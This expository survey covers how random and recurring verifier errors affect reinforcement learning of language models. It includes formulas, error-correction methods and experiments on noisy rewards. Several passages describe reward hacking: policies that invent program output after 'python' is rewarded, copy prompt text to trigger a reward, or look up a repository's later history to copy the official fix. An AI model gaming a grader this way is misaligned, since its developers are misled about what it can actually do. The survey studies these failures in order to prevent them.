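| 90% | 30% | 4.3 times | 3.0 times |
| 60% | 0% | 1.3 times | 4.5 times |

False positives cause most of their delay at the start. When the policy is right 1% of the time, a perfect verifier gives a correct rollout an average advantage of about +10, because rewards are rare. The verifier in the top row also rewards 40% of the wrong rollouts, which makes rewards common, so a correct rollout gets only about +1.2. False negatives cause their delay near the end, when most of the outputs without a reward are correct ones that the verifier rejected. Doubling the training time eventually cuts the remaining error to a half with false negatives and to a quarter without them.

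A real policy can be right or wrong in many ways, so Rad and colleagues extend the equation by grouping outputs into recurring lines of reasoning. The sign of $J$ still determines whether wrong answers as a whole become more or less common. If $J$ is positive, the correct line of reasoning that was most common at the start gradually displaces the other correct ones. The wrong lines of reasoning become closer to equally common, which slows their decline.

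### What the result assumes

The equation's most important assumption is that every wrong output has the same chance of a reward. Systematic errors, such as those of a test suite, don't fit it. The equation also describes only one prompt at a time. A verifier with an average $J$ of 0.6 can still have a negative $J$ on particular prompts, such as those with a wrong answer key.

The policy must also sometimes produce a correct answer. If $p$ is exactly 1, the equation gives no change, because there is no correct rollout to reinforce. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can make existing abilities more reliable but can't be relied on to create new ones.

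The "not fate" conclusion holds only in the limit of unlimited training. Progress is slow when the policy is nearly always wrong or nearly always right, so a real run may stop long before the policy trained on noisy rewards catches up. The derivation also assumes very large groups and very small updates. Smaller groups add random fluctuations, with a size inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. The method's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability matters little if updates stay small.

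Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as it learned to write Python programs. Accuracy on problems outside the training set rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, which supports the boundary at zero. The experiment is weaker evidence that noisy training eventually catches up with error-free training, because the runs lasted only two passes through the training problems.

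### How much noise a real run tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise at several levels harms training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The reward was the share of a problem's three tests that the program passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed every test result for the whole group of rollouts with a fixed probability. They scored the trained models on 90 other problems, using accurate test results.

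Training without noise reached an average score of 0.890 over two late evaluations. Models trained with 5% to 20% noise scored within 1 percentage point of that. Scores were 1.4 points lower at 25% noise and 2.0 points lower at 30%, and they dropped substantially at noise levels of 40% and above.

The 95% intervals for these differences from clean training are wider than the differences themselves. At 20% noise, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the data are consistent with no loss and also with a loss of almost 3 points. At 5% noise, it runs from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 2.7. The intervals account only for variation between the three to six runs per setting, not for the choice of the 90 problems.

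Reversing a fraction $x$ of the verdicts gives a $J$ of $1 - 2x$, so $J$ is still 0.2 at 40% noise. According to the equation, a policy trained with that much noise should eventually catch up with one trained on clean verdicts, but it had not done so when training stopped. At its best, 75.6% of its programs passed all three tests, compared with 81.4% after clean training. When each model had 16 attempts at a problem, though, both solved about the same number of problems at least once. The noisy model could still write correct programs, but less reliably, which is consistent with slower learning. A longer run would be needed to tell whether the gap is temporary or permanent.

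A smaller experiment on graduate-level science questions gave similar results. Qwen3 8B scored 54.0% before training, 60.0% after clean training, 60.4% after training with 5% noise, and 60.3% with 30% noise. The test had 198 questions, so the three trained models differed by less than one question. The experiment used one run per setting and a different training algorithm, so it is only a rough check.

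### The same noise rate in four patterns

Reversing all the rewards in a group, from $r$ to $1-r$, is a mild form of noise. The standard deviation stays the same and every advantage changes sign. If 10% of groups are reversed, the average update is 90% of the clean update minus 10% of it, or 80%.

On hard prompts, independent errors do more damage than errors that reverse all the rewards in a group. Suppose one in eight outputs is correct and the group is large. With clean rewards, the advantage gap between correct and wrong outputs is 3.0. If the rewards are reversed in 10% of groups, the gap averages 2.4. If the verifier instead misjudges 10% of rollouts independently, $J$ is still 0.8, but the extra rewards raise the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.33 to 0.40, and the gap falls to 2.0.

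Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns at a noise rate of 10%. The table gives the score at the last checkpoint.

| What the noise reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

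For both models, errors on individual rollouts lowered scores by 2 to 5 points compared with clean training, more than errors shared by the whole group did. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, the main experiment's tolerance of 20% noise applies to the mildest error pattern. Rad and colleagues modelled independent errors on single rollouts, which are probably closer to the mistakes of an inconsistent judge. This study does not include a comparable series of noise levels for such errors.

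Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with judging models that predicted whether each test would pass. A judge with 30 billion parameters led to a peak score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. A judge with 4 billion led to a peak of 0.704, and the score then fell to 0.652 while the judge's own reward kept rising. Each result comes from a single run. The second judge's errors were probably not random, since random errors with a positive $J$ should not make a policy worse as training continues. (The study can't settle whether a judge's false positives or its false negatives matter more.)

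### Can more compute make up for a worse verifier?

If noise only slows learning, a developer could compensate for a poor verifier with extra computation. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, another ICML 2026 paper, tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment added controlled false positives and false negatives to the rewards for GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and varied the number of rollouts per prompt. Models trained with noisy rewards remained less accurate than those trained with clean rewards, even with many more rollouts, and each increase in rollouts helped less than the one before.

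This is good evidence against sampling more rollouts to compensate for a bad verifier. It is weaker evidence against Rad and colleagues, because their prediction is about the number of updates. In their equation, a larger group makes each update less erratic but doesn't increase its average effect. A policy trained on noisy rewards would therefore lag behind after a given number of updates, even with infinitely large groups. The direct test would be to continue the noisy runs for several times as many updates and see whether the gap closes.

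In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang dispute that models tolerate noise at all. Plesner and colleagues describe the paper as a rebuttal to *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao and colleagues found that Qwen models can learn mathematics from incorrect reward signals.

Such gains complicate every test of noise on these models. A random reward has a $J$ of zero, so by the equation it should produce no systematic improvement. Any improvement must come from something other than information about which answers are right, such as training that strengthens behaviors the model already had. Suppose a model's score rises by 40 points with clean training, 30 with a noisy verifier and 25 with random rewards. Only 15 of the 40 points depend on correct grading, and the noisy verifier preserves 5 of those, or a third. Without the random-reward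 result, it would appear to preserve three quarters of the benefit. An experiment on noise therefore needs a comparison run with random rewards, and preferably models from more than one family.

The MBPP experiment has a similar complication. Plesner and colleagues subtracted 0.25 from the reward whenever a response had no properly marked code block, and the noise never altered this penalty. The policy could therefore still learn to format its answers even at 50% noise, where the test results carry no information on average. Early responses often hit the length limit before they were finished, so part of the rise from the untrained model's 0.487 may come from better formatting, which Plesner and colleagues could not separate from better programming.

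### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, the reward itself can be adjusted. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this, and both assume that $J$ is positive. Their *backward correction* replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f}{J}.$$

For the verifier that rewards 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, a reward of 1 becomes 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.3/0.6, or −0.5. On average, outputs then receive the same rewards that a perfect verifier would give: 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 for a correct output and 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0 for a wrong one.

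The corrected rewards are right on average, but individual rewards become more extreme as $J$ shrinks. If the verifier rewarded 50% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, the corrected reward would be +6 for outputs it accepted and −4 for those it rejected. Small errors in the assumed rates would then have large effects too.

The *forward correction* avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate, $1-t$. It multiplies the update for each rewarded rollout by $1-t$ and the update for each unrewarded one by $-t$. In the example, the multipliers are +0.1 and −0.9. The average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for a correct output and 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6 for a wrong one. The policy learns by making wrong outputs less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

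Neither correction works if a developer feeds the adjusted rewards into GRPO, because both only shift or rescale the rewards, and GRPO's normalisation cancels such changes. For the same reason, a partial credit of 0.2 gets the same advantage as a full reward if every other response in the group scores zero. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalisation and use the adjusted rewards directly to weight each update.

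This makes their results harder to interpret. If errors are random, the uncorrected reward already moves the policy in the right direction on average, but its effect is scaled by $J$. The corrections should then affect the size and variability of the updates rather than their direction. Any gain over ordinary GRPO could come from using the correct error rates or from dropping the normalisation. A run with neither normalisation nor correction would separate the two.

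### How well the corrections work

Cai and colleagues first trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics with artificial errors in the rewards, usually a 10% false-positive rate and a 20% false-negative rate. Both corrections brought the results close to those of training without the added errors.

In a harder test, the false-negative rate was 5% for answers in some formats and 45% in others, while the false-positive rate was 20% in all of them. The verifier still rewarded correct answers more often than wrong ones in every format, but training on its rewards without correction lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward correction instead raised the score to 31.2%, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

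The fall below the untrained score is hard to reconcile with the idea that noise only slows learning. So is the drop in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.7% to 50.0% after noisy training. Clean training left the score at 61.1%. Plesner and colleagues found much smaller losses at similar noise rates, but they trained different models on a different task. One possible explanation is that noisy updates made the mathematics runs unstable, an effect that an equation for the average update can't capture.

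The gains were smaller with a real verifier. A rule-based checker graded the answers, and a small language model called TinyV re-examined a random 10% of the checker's rejections. The table gives average accuracy on the same six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rules only | Judge only | Rules and appeals | With forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
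| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat the rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Reinstating rejected answers on appeal, without the correction, did worse than the rules alone for three of the four models. Training only on a judge's verdicts did worse than the rules for all four and left the Llama model below its starting score.

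The corrections depend on error rates that a developer has to estimate. Cai and colleagues use the appeals to estimate the false-negative rate. Suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,000 answers, and TinyV re-examines 60 of the 600 rejected ones and reinstates 12. That suggests the rules wrongly rejected 120 answers, so the estimated false-negative rate is 120 out of 520 correct answers, or 23%. They update this estimate at every training step because the rate can change with the policy. The calculation assumes that the rules accept no wrong answers and that TinyV is right whenever it reinstates one. If half of the 12 were wrong, the true rate would be 13%.

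An error of that size may be tolerable for the forward correction. When Cai and colleagues supplied false-negative rates between 10% and 30% in place of the true 20%, its results hardly changed. The backward correction did worse when they overestimated the rates. It also needs the false-positive rate, which can't be estimated from appeals against rejections because those appeals never include wrong answers that earned the reward.

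## What happens when the same errors recur

When errors are random, a particular kind of wrong answer earns the reward only occasionally, so on average training still discourages it. A systematic error rewards that kind of answer every time, and longer training just repeats the error.

Suppose a policy answers 20% of its prompts correctly. One verifier accepts a random 10% of the wrong answers. Another accepts every wrong answer that contains the word "therefore", and 10% of wrong answers contain it. At this point the two verifiers have the same false-positive rate, mean reward (0.28) and Youden's index (0.9). The table gives the average advantages in large groups.

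| Rollout | Random errors | Recurring error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.60 | +1.60 |
| Wrong, with "therefore" | −0.40 | +1.60 |
| Wrong, without "therefore" | −0.40 | −0.62 |

If the verifier accepts every answer containing "therefore", adding the word to a wrong answer makes training reinforce that answer as strongly as a correct one, instead of discouraging it. With random errors, adding the word gains nothing. The false-positive rate rises as the word spreads through the model's outputs. If every output comes to contain it, the verifier accepts every wrong answer and Youden's index is zero, even though the verifier hasn't changed. So the index at the start of training can't determine the outcome, although it does when errors are random.

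### Saturation and conflict

A recurring error can stop learning through saturation. Once nearly every rollout earns the reward, nearly all advantages are zero, so the policy keeps what it has already learned but hardly improves. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of solving each problem and the verifier accepts 98% of its wrong answers. With four rollouts per group, about 97% of groups would contain only rewarded rollouts. With an error-free verifier, about 84% of groups would contain both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts, which gives the policy something to learn from.

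A recurring error can also reverse learning if the rewarded habit conflicts with correct work. The verifier still rewards correct answers, but a genuine attempt can fail. A policy that solves 20% of its problems earns the reward on one genuine attempt in five, but it earns the reward every time it uses the habit. Training therefore favours the habit, and if the policy can't combine it with genuine attempts, accuracy falls. Once every response uses the habit, the reward saturates and does nothing to push the policy back.

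### Planted errors in sums

Egashira and colleagues planted recurring errors in the verifier for their decimal sums, which had three to six numbers each. They set the difficulty so that both models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, started at about 20% accuracy and could reach about 90% with a clean verifier. They trained the models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Every step used new sums, so the models could increase their reward only by learning behaviour that worked on any sum, not by memorising answers.

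The runs followed four patterns. In ideal training, accuracy climbed as it does with an oracle. In delayed training, it climbed more slowly to a similar level. In a plateau, it rose but levelled off well below that level. In a collapse, it fell, sometimes almost to zero. The table gives accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

| Wrong answers the verifier accepted | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B | Pattern |
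|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | ideal |
| A random 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% | delayed |
| A random 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% | delayed |
| Within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Within 100% of the true value | 66.9% | 50.8% | plateau |
| Containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did less damage than any of the recurring errors in the table. The patterns were the same across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for 250 steps. Two other training algorithms gave similar results, except that one policy rewarded for near misses stayed on its plateau until about step 200 and then declined slightly.

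Some recurring errors do little harm because they are hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any output whose length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. Training came closer to a plateau when the range was easier to hit, either because it was wide or because it was around 300, roughly the length that clean training produces.

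### Rewarding near misses

For the sum whose answer is 79.637, a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6, which is much easier to achieve than getting every digit right. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, almost every rollout earned the reward, and learning stalled. Accuracy did not fall, because learning to approximate the answer doesn't interfere with calculating it exactly.

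The plateau may overstate the benefit of training. Making the untrained Qwen model's sampling less random raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%, so part of the rise to 69.2% may reflect more consistent outputs rather than better arithmetic. The OLMo model solved fewer sums at least once in 16 attempts after training with the 10% tolerance (70.4%) than before training (75.8%).

Egashira and colleagues then cut the accepted range in half, keeping only the part above the true value or only the part below it. This verifier accepts fewer wrong answers, so its false-positive rate starts lower. Yet both models did worse than with the full range, especially OLMo. The false-positive rate again approached 1, but every rewarded error was in the same direction. Answers spread evenly over a symmetric range are right on average, whereas answers spread evenly from the true value to 10% above it are on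 average 5% too high, so the reward trains the policy to overestimate.

Anyone who chose a verifier by its measured false-positive rate or Youden's index would pick the one-sided verifier, even though it trains a worse policy.

The outcome also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, collapsed under most of the tolerances tested and reached a plateau only when the tolerance was 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them encouraged no further improvement, though this explains the plateau better than the collapses.

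### One word that stalls learning and one that destroys it

The verifiers that rewarded "Certainly" and "python" followed the same rule with different words, but the words led to different behaviour. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened its answers with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum, usually correctly. Including the word did not interfere with the arithmetic, so training reached saturation without a conflict between the two.

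A policy rewarded for using the word "python" replaced its step-by-step calculation with a short program for the sum and a block of supposed output, and its accuracy collapsed. Nothing ran the program, so the policy invented the output. In one example, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

To predict which habits are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a habit. They calculate each rollout's advantage from the oracle's rewards, not the training verifier's, and average it over the rollouts that show the habit. If $S_t$ is the set of rollouts with habit $t$ and $A^*(y)$ is the oracle advantage of rollout $y$, the conditional advantage is

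$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

Suppose two of four rollouts are correct. The oracle's mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct rollouts have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the habit appears in one correct rollout and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is

$$\frac{1 - 1 - 1}{3} = -\frac{1}{3}.$$

Rollouts with this habit tend to be worse than average, so rewarding the habit makes the policy less likely to produce correct work. If the habit had appeared in both correct rollouts and one wrong one, its value would be +1/3. A habit unrelated to correctness has a value near zero.

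### Predicting the outcome from the habit

Egashira and colleagues tested the idea with about 60 three-word phrases. For each phrase, they trained the OLMo model once with a verifier that accepted any output containing the phrase. They chose the phrases from those that appeared in 5% to 15% of 10,240 outputs from the untrained model. Four of the results show the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
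|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A habit with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether it was common or rare at the start. Because the habit accompanies correct answers, it spreads as the policy improves, and the reward saturates once every output contains it.

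Whether a habit with a negative value took over or died out depended on how common it was at the start. The verifier's error makes such a habit more common, while learning to solve the sums makes it less common. If the phrases appeared independently in each rollout, about 42% of groups of four would contain "reason step by" at the start of training, compared with 22% for "let me verify". In groups without the phrase, only correct answers earn the reward, and the policy learns to do without it. "Reason step by" took over, while "let me verify" died out and training went almost as well as with a clean verifier.

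Frequency may not fully explain the results for those two phrases. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, so the policy could earn the reward by copying them, and it ended up repeating the prompt without ever giving an answer. Copying the prompt would not have earned the reward for "Let me verify".

A reward error does no harm as long as the model never produces the output that triggers it. The instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other models had no effect on it.

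The measure has limits as a forecasting tool. It requires an oracle, and the developer must already know which habit the verifier rewards. It also describes what accompanies a habit before training, and the policy may later learn another way to produce that habit. Single words followed the trend less closely than phrases did. Each phrase had only one run, and 18 runs hit a four-hour limit before finishing, some because collapsing policies wrote very long outputs.

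### Using an oracle some of the time

A developer who can't use an oracle at every step may still be able to use one occasionally. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty verifier with an oracle that used exact arithmetic. For the errors that caused a plateau, using the oracle at one step in ten was mostly enough to delay learning rather than stop it. The oracle was then needed for 50 of 500 steps, or 12,800 graded rollouts instead of 128,000. For the error that caused a collapse, using the oracle at one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, but using it at one step in two prevented it.

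In most cases the policy kept the habit but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1. Because the faulty verifier then rewarded every rollout, all the advantages at its steps were zero, and in effect only the oracle's steps trained the policy. This saturation, which is normally the problem, kept the faulty verifier from doing further damage. A habit that can't be combined with correct work doesn't allow this, which is probably why the collapsing runs needed the oracle much more often.

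Errors that recur less reliably are less harmful. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. The Qwen model's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policies never exploited the error and training was close to ideal. Part of the explanation may be that exploiting an unreliable error can earn less reward than trying to solve the problem. An invented answer that is rewarded 80% of the time earns more on average than a genuine attempt at 20% accuracy, but less than one at 90%.

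### Weak tests in larger training runs

*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that natural faults in a test suite can do damage similar to that of planted errors. The team, at Nvidia, trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on competition programming and rewarded only programs that passed every test. They had selected 8,520 problems with strong tests, and then tried adding problems with poorer tests.

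One experiment added problems with weak tests, including some from the training set of another project, DeepCoder, whose tests accepted programs that failed the official tests. Accuracy on the evaluation problems dropped suddenly midway through training. The other experiment added problems whose tests were faulty or could not be confirmed, and so might reject correct programs. Accuracy levelled off early and did not improve further.

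These results look like a collapse and a plateau, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. The added problems differed from the original ones in more than their tests, for example in subject and difficulty. Nobody trained a comparison model on the same added problems with repaired tests. Chen and colleagues don't say what share of rewards went to wrong programs, and they report no repeat runs. The added problems with weak tests were also unfiltered, so some of those tests may have rejected correct programs too. Chen and colleagues suspect that performance dropped because the policy learned to ignore special cases or to write programs that are too slow, but they did not test this.

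A sudden drop can have other causes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent on 160 software tasks with two public training set-ups. In both, success climbed to about 70% and then became unstable. One cause was a recurring error outside the tests. The software around the model repaired its malformed commands, so a badly formatted rollout could still earn a reward, and training reinforced the bad formatting. Withholding the reward for commands that were still invalid after this repair delayed the collapse to the 42nd pass through the tasks. Checking the raw text as well prevented it. Fixing other engineering faults raised the agent's success from around 80% to over 95%.

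Liu and colleagues also made the matched comparison that Chen and colleagues' experiments lack. They collected 4,889 tasks, drawn from real software projects, whose tests had accepted a plausible but wrong patch. One task asked for a fix to a function that inverts black-and-white images, but its test called the function and ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed. They trained two copies of the 4-billion-parameter model on the same tasks, one with the original tests and the other with strengthened tests.

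The model trained with strengthened tests outperformed the one trained with the original tests at every checkpoint compared. On SWE-bench Verified, it reached 59.1% after 200 steps, while the other model's best score in 350 steps was 55.5%. Saturation may have contributed to the gap. The training procedure permanently retired any task on which all eight rollouts passed, and after 250 steps it had retired 40.9% of tasks in the run with the original tests and 29.0% in the run with the strengthened ones. The policy had probably not learned to solve some of the extra retired tasks.

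The comparison is much cleaner than Chen and colleagues' but still limited. Most of the results in *Arctic-SWE* come from a single seed, and the paper doesn't identify which shortcuts the policy used. A language model wrote the strengthened tests, and the researchers confirmed that each new suite accepted the reference patch and rejected the unrepaired code. For most tasks, however, they did not confirm that the new suite rejected the wrong patch that had exposed the weakness in the original tests.

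### Why natural errors did so little harm in one experiment

These results seem to conflict with *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, where training on naturally weak tests barely reduced performance on new tasks. The main difference is probably how widely a rewarded mistake can be reused. Writing "python" earned the reward on every sum, whereas a wrong program for one MBPP exercise earns it only on that exercise. The policy would therefore have to learn a separate mistake for each exercise, and it saw each one only about three times.

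Neither saturation nor conflict was strong in that experiment. Even on exercises where every accepted program in the initial audit had been wrong, 77% of the groups that counted still contained both passing and failing programs, so the advantages did not vanish. A mistake in one short exercise also does not necessarily displace correct work in another. The author then tested whether training had made the accepted wrong programs more probable than the correct ones, but by too little to show in the outputs. After matching programs by length, the author found no clear sign of this in the DeepSeek and Llama models.

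Any learning lost to weak tests would also have been harder to detect in this experiment, because training raised the Qwen model's score on new tasks by only about 2 points. Egashira and colleagues' models gained 65 points or more with a clean verifier, and Liu and colleagues' model gained nearly 12 with strengthened tests. Every task in Liu and colleagues' comparison also had weak tests, whereas fewer than a third of the MBPP exercises did.

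Real training environments can contain shortcuts that work on almost every task. In another of Liu and colleagues' runs, with a 9-billion-parameter model, the software projects still contained their later history, including the official fix. The share of rollouts in which the model looked at this later history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. A copied official fix is correct, so these rewards were flawed positives rather than false positives in the strict sense. But the habit spread as "python" did, because one command was useful on almost every task.

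### When a wrong program competes with a correct one

If a policy returns to the same task many times, the solutions it produces most often at the start may determine whether a weak test suite does harm. This is an inference from Rad and colleagues' equations, not an experimental result. In those equations, the most common correct line of reasoning displaces the others. A wrong program that the tests always accept earns the same rewards as a correct one, so the more common of the two should have the advantage, whether or not it is correct.

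Equal rewards don't lead to equal growth, because the policy writes the more common program more often and so reinforces it more often. If $y_i$ is program $i$'s share of all accepted programs, the equations give

$$\dot y_i \propto y_i \Big( y_i - \sum_j y_j^2 \Big),$$

so a program gains ground only if its share exceeds the sum of the squared shares.

Suppose that in the leap-year task, where the tests miss the year 1900, the policy writes the shortcut `year % 4 == 0` in 30% of rollouts and the full rule in 10%, and the other 60% fail. The shortcut then makes up 75% of accepted programs and the full rule 25%. The squares of these shares sum to 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625, which lies between the two shares, so the shortcut gains and the full rule loses. If the failing programs all differ from one another, the equations imply that the full rule will have fallen from 10% of rollouts to well under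 1% by the time only 1% of rollouts fail. If the starting frequencies were swapped, the shortcut would disappear instead, even with the same tests.

A real policy may behave differently. The equations treat each task separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so it could learn the rule for century years from another task. Very few groups contain a failing program late in training, and without one every advantage is zero, so a real run may end with the policy still writing both programs. The MBPP experiment trained on each exercise too few times to test the prediction. A better test would train on the same weakly tested tasks hundreds of times and record how often the policy writes each program.

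## Whether false positives do more harm than false negatives

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, by Huang and colleagues, and an early version of Plesner and colleagues' study of noisy rewards both concluded that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The usual argument is that a false positive reinforces something wrong, while a false negative only withholds a reward from something right, and that a policy can learn to produce false positives and to avoid false negatives.

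Whether false positives do more harm can also depend on whether the two kinds of error are compared at equal rates or in equal numbers. Suppose a policy gets 10 of 1,000 outputs right. A verifier with a 10% false-positive rate accepts 99 wrong outputs, while one with a 10% false-negative rate rejects only one correct output. Comparing verifiers that make the same number of errors removes this imbalance.

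### A false negative can punish a correct answer

A false negative can either withhold a signal or penalise correct behaviour, depending on the training algorithm. If an agent in a game collects bonuses along the way, a missing bonus mostly leaves good behaviour unreinforced. But GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group, so a correct rollout that gets no reward can have a negative advantage.

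Suppose four of eight rollouts are right. With a clean verifier, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the verifier accepts one of the wrong rollouts, that rollout's advantage rises from −1 to +0.77. If it instead rejects one of the right ones, that rollout's advantage falls by the same amount, from +1 to −0.77.

This also holds at the extremes. When all eight rollouts are wrong, a single false positive gets an advantage of +2.65, and when all eight are right, a single false negative gets −2.65. If a false negative removes the group's only reward, all the advantages are zero, so the error only withholds a signal.

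The long-term effects are less symmetrical. A false negative on an easy prompt shifts probability mostly to other correct answers, while a false positive on a hard prompt makes the policy more likely to repeat the wrong answer. If the errors are random, later groups tend to undo both changes. If they recur, the policy may end up with a different correct answer after false negatives, but with a wrong one after false positives.

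### Random errors: the stage of training matters

The equation for random errors gives a direct comparison. At a given accuracy, the speed of learning is proportional to $J/\sigma$, where $J$ is Youden's index and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation with a clean verifier, the speed relative to clean training is

$$\frac{J\,\sigma_0}{\sigma}.$$

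At 1% accuracy, $\sigma_0$ is √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995. A 10% false-positive rate raises the mean reward to 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.109, so $\sigma$ is √(0.109 × 0.891), or 0.312. The relative speed is 0.9 × 0.0995/0.312, or 29%. A 10% false-negative rate lowers the mean reward to 0.009, so $\sigma$ is 0.0944 and the relative speed is 0.9 × 0.0995/0.0944, or 95%. Both verifiers have a $J$ of 0.9, but false positives make rewards much more common, which shrinks the advantage assigned to a rare correct answer.

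At 99% accuracy, the two figures swap. The equation assumes large groups, so the table also gives the average for groups of eight, calculated from the probability of each possible number of rewards.

| Policy is right | 10% false positives, large groups | 10% false negatives, large groups | 10% false positives, groups of eight | 10% false negatives, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 29% | 95% | 79% | 90% |
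| 10% of the time | 69% | 94% | 82% | 91% |
| 50% of the time | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% of the time | 94% | 69% | 91% | 82% |
| 99% of the time | 95% | 29% | 90% | 79% |

The difference is much smaller in groups of eight. A rare correct rollout can get an advantage of about +10 in a large group but at most +2.65 in a group of eight, so false positives can't reduce its advantage as much.

Comparing the two errors at equal counts instead of equal rates reverses the ranking. Suppose the policy is right 1% of the time and the verifier makes five mistakes per 1,000 outputs. If it accepts five of the 990 wrong outputs, learning in large groups proceeds at 81% of its speed with an error-free verifier. If it rejects five of the 10 correct ones, the speed falls to 71%. In groups of eight, the figures are 99% and 50%, because most groups with any correct rollout have only one. So early in training,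 false positives do more harm at equal rates and false negatives do more harm at equal counts, and both rankings reverse late in training.

Over a whole run, the differences between false positives and false negatives can cancel out. With large groups and a 10% false-positive rate, going from 1% to 50% accuracy takes about 2.1 times as long as it would without reward errors. With a 10% false-negative rate, it takes about 1.1 times as long. These figures swap between 50% and 99% accuracy, so either kind of error makes the full run about 1.6 times as long. Which error slows training more therefore depends on the accuracy at which the run starts and stops. Real runs mix easy and hard prompts, so both effects can occur in the same training step.

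### Errors that a policy can seek or avoid

The case against false positives is stronger on the second premise, which concerns recurring errors. A policy can raise its reward by dropping a format that the verifier wrongly rejects, which removes those false negatives without any loss of accuracy. It can also raise its reward by learning to use a word that the verifier wrongly rewards, but this produces more false positives.

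In their early version, Plesner and colleagues went further and suggested that false negatives push a model to try different solutions, which does little harm when a problem has many correct ones. But the model can only switch to another correct solution if it sometimes finds one that the verifier accepts. When an answer key is wrong, or a test requires an error message that the task never mentions, there may be no such solution. If the model rarely solves a problem and the verifier rejects the only correct answer in a group of samples, no sample is rewarded, so training doesn't push the model towards a different solution.

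False negatives can also do harm when the policy learns to avoid them. If a time limit rejects a slow but valid method, the policy may stop using that method even on other problems that require it.

The experiments at Nvidia loosely fit the premise that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Adding problems with weak tests led to a sudden drop in performance, while adding problems whose tests might reject correct programs led only to a plateau. However, the experiments did not isolate the effect of the type of error.

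### Missing rewards and extra rewards

Huang and colleagues compared false positives with false negatives using simulated rewards for an agent that follows instructions. The false-negative version rewarded the agent only for reaching states that the instructions described, and left out some of those rewards. The false-positive version gave all of those rewards and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at other locations on the map. The false positives lowered the final training score more than the false negatives did.

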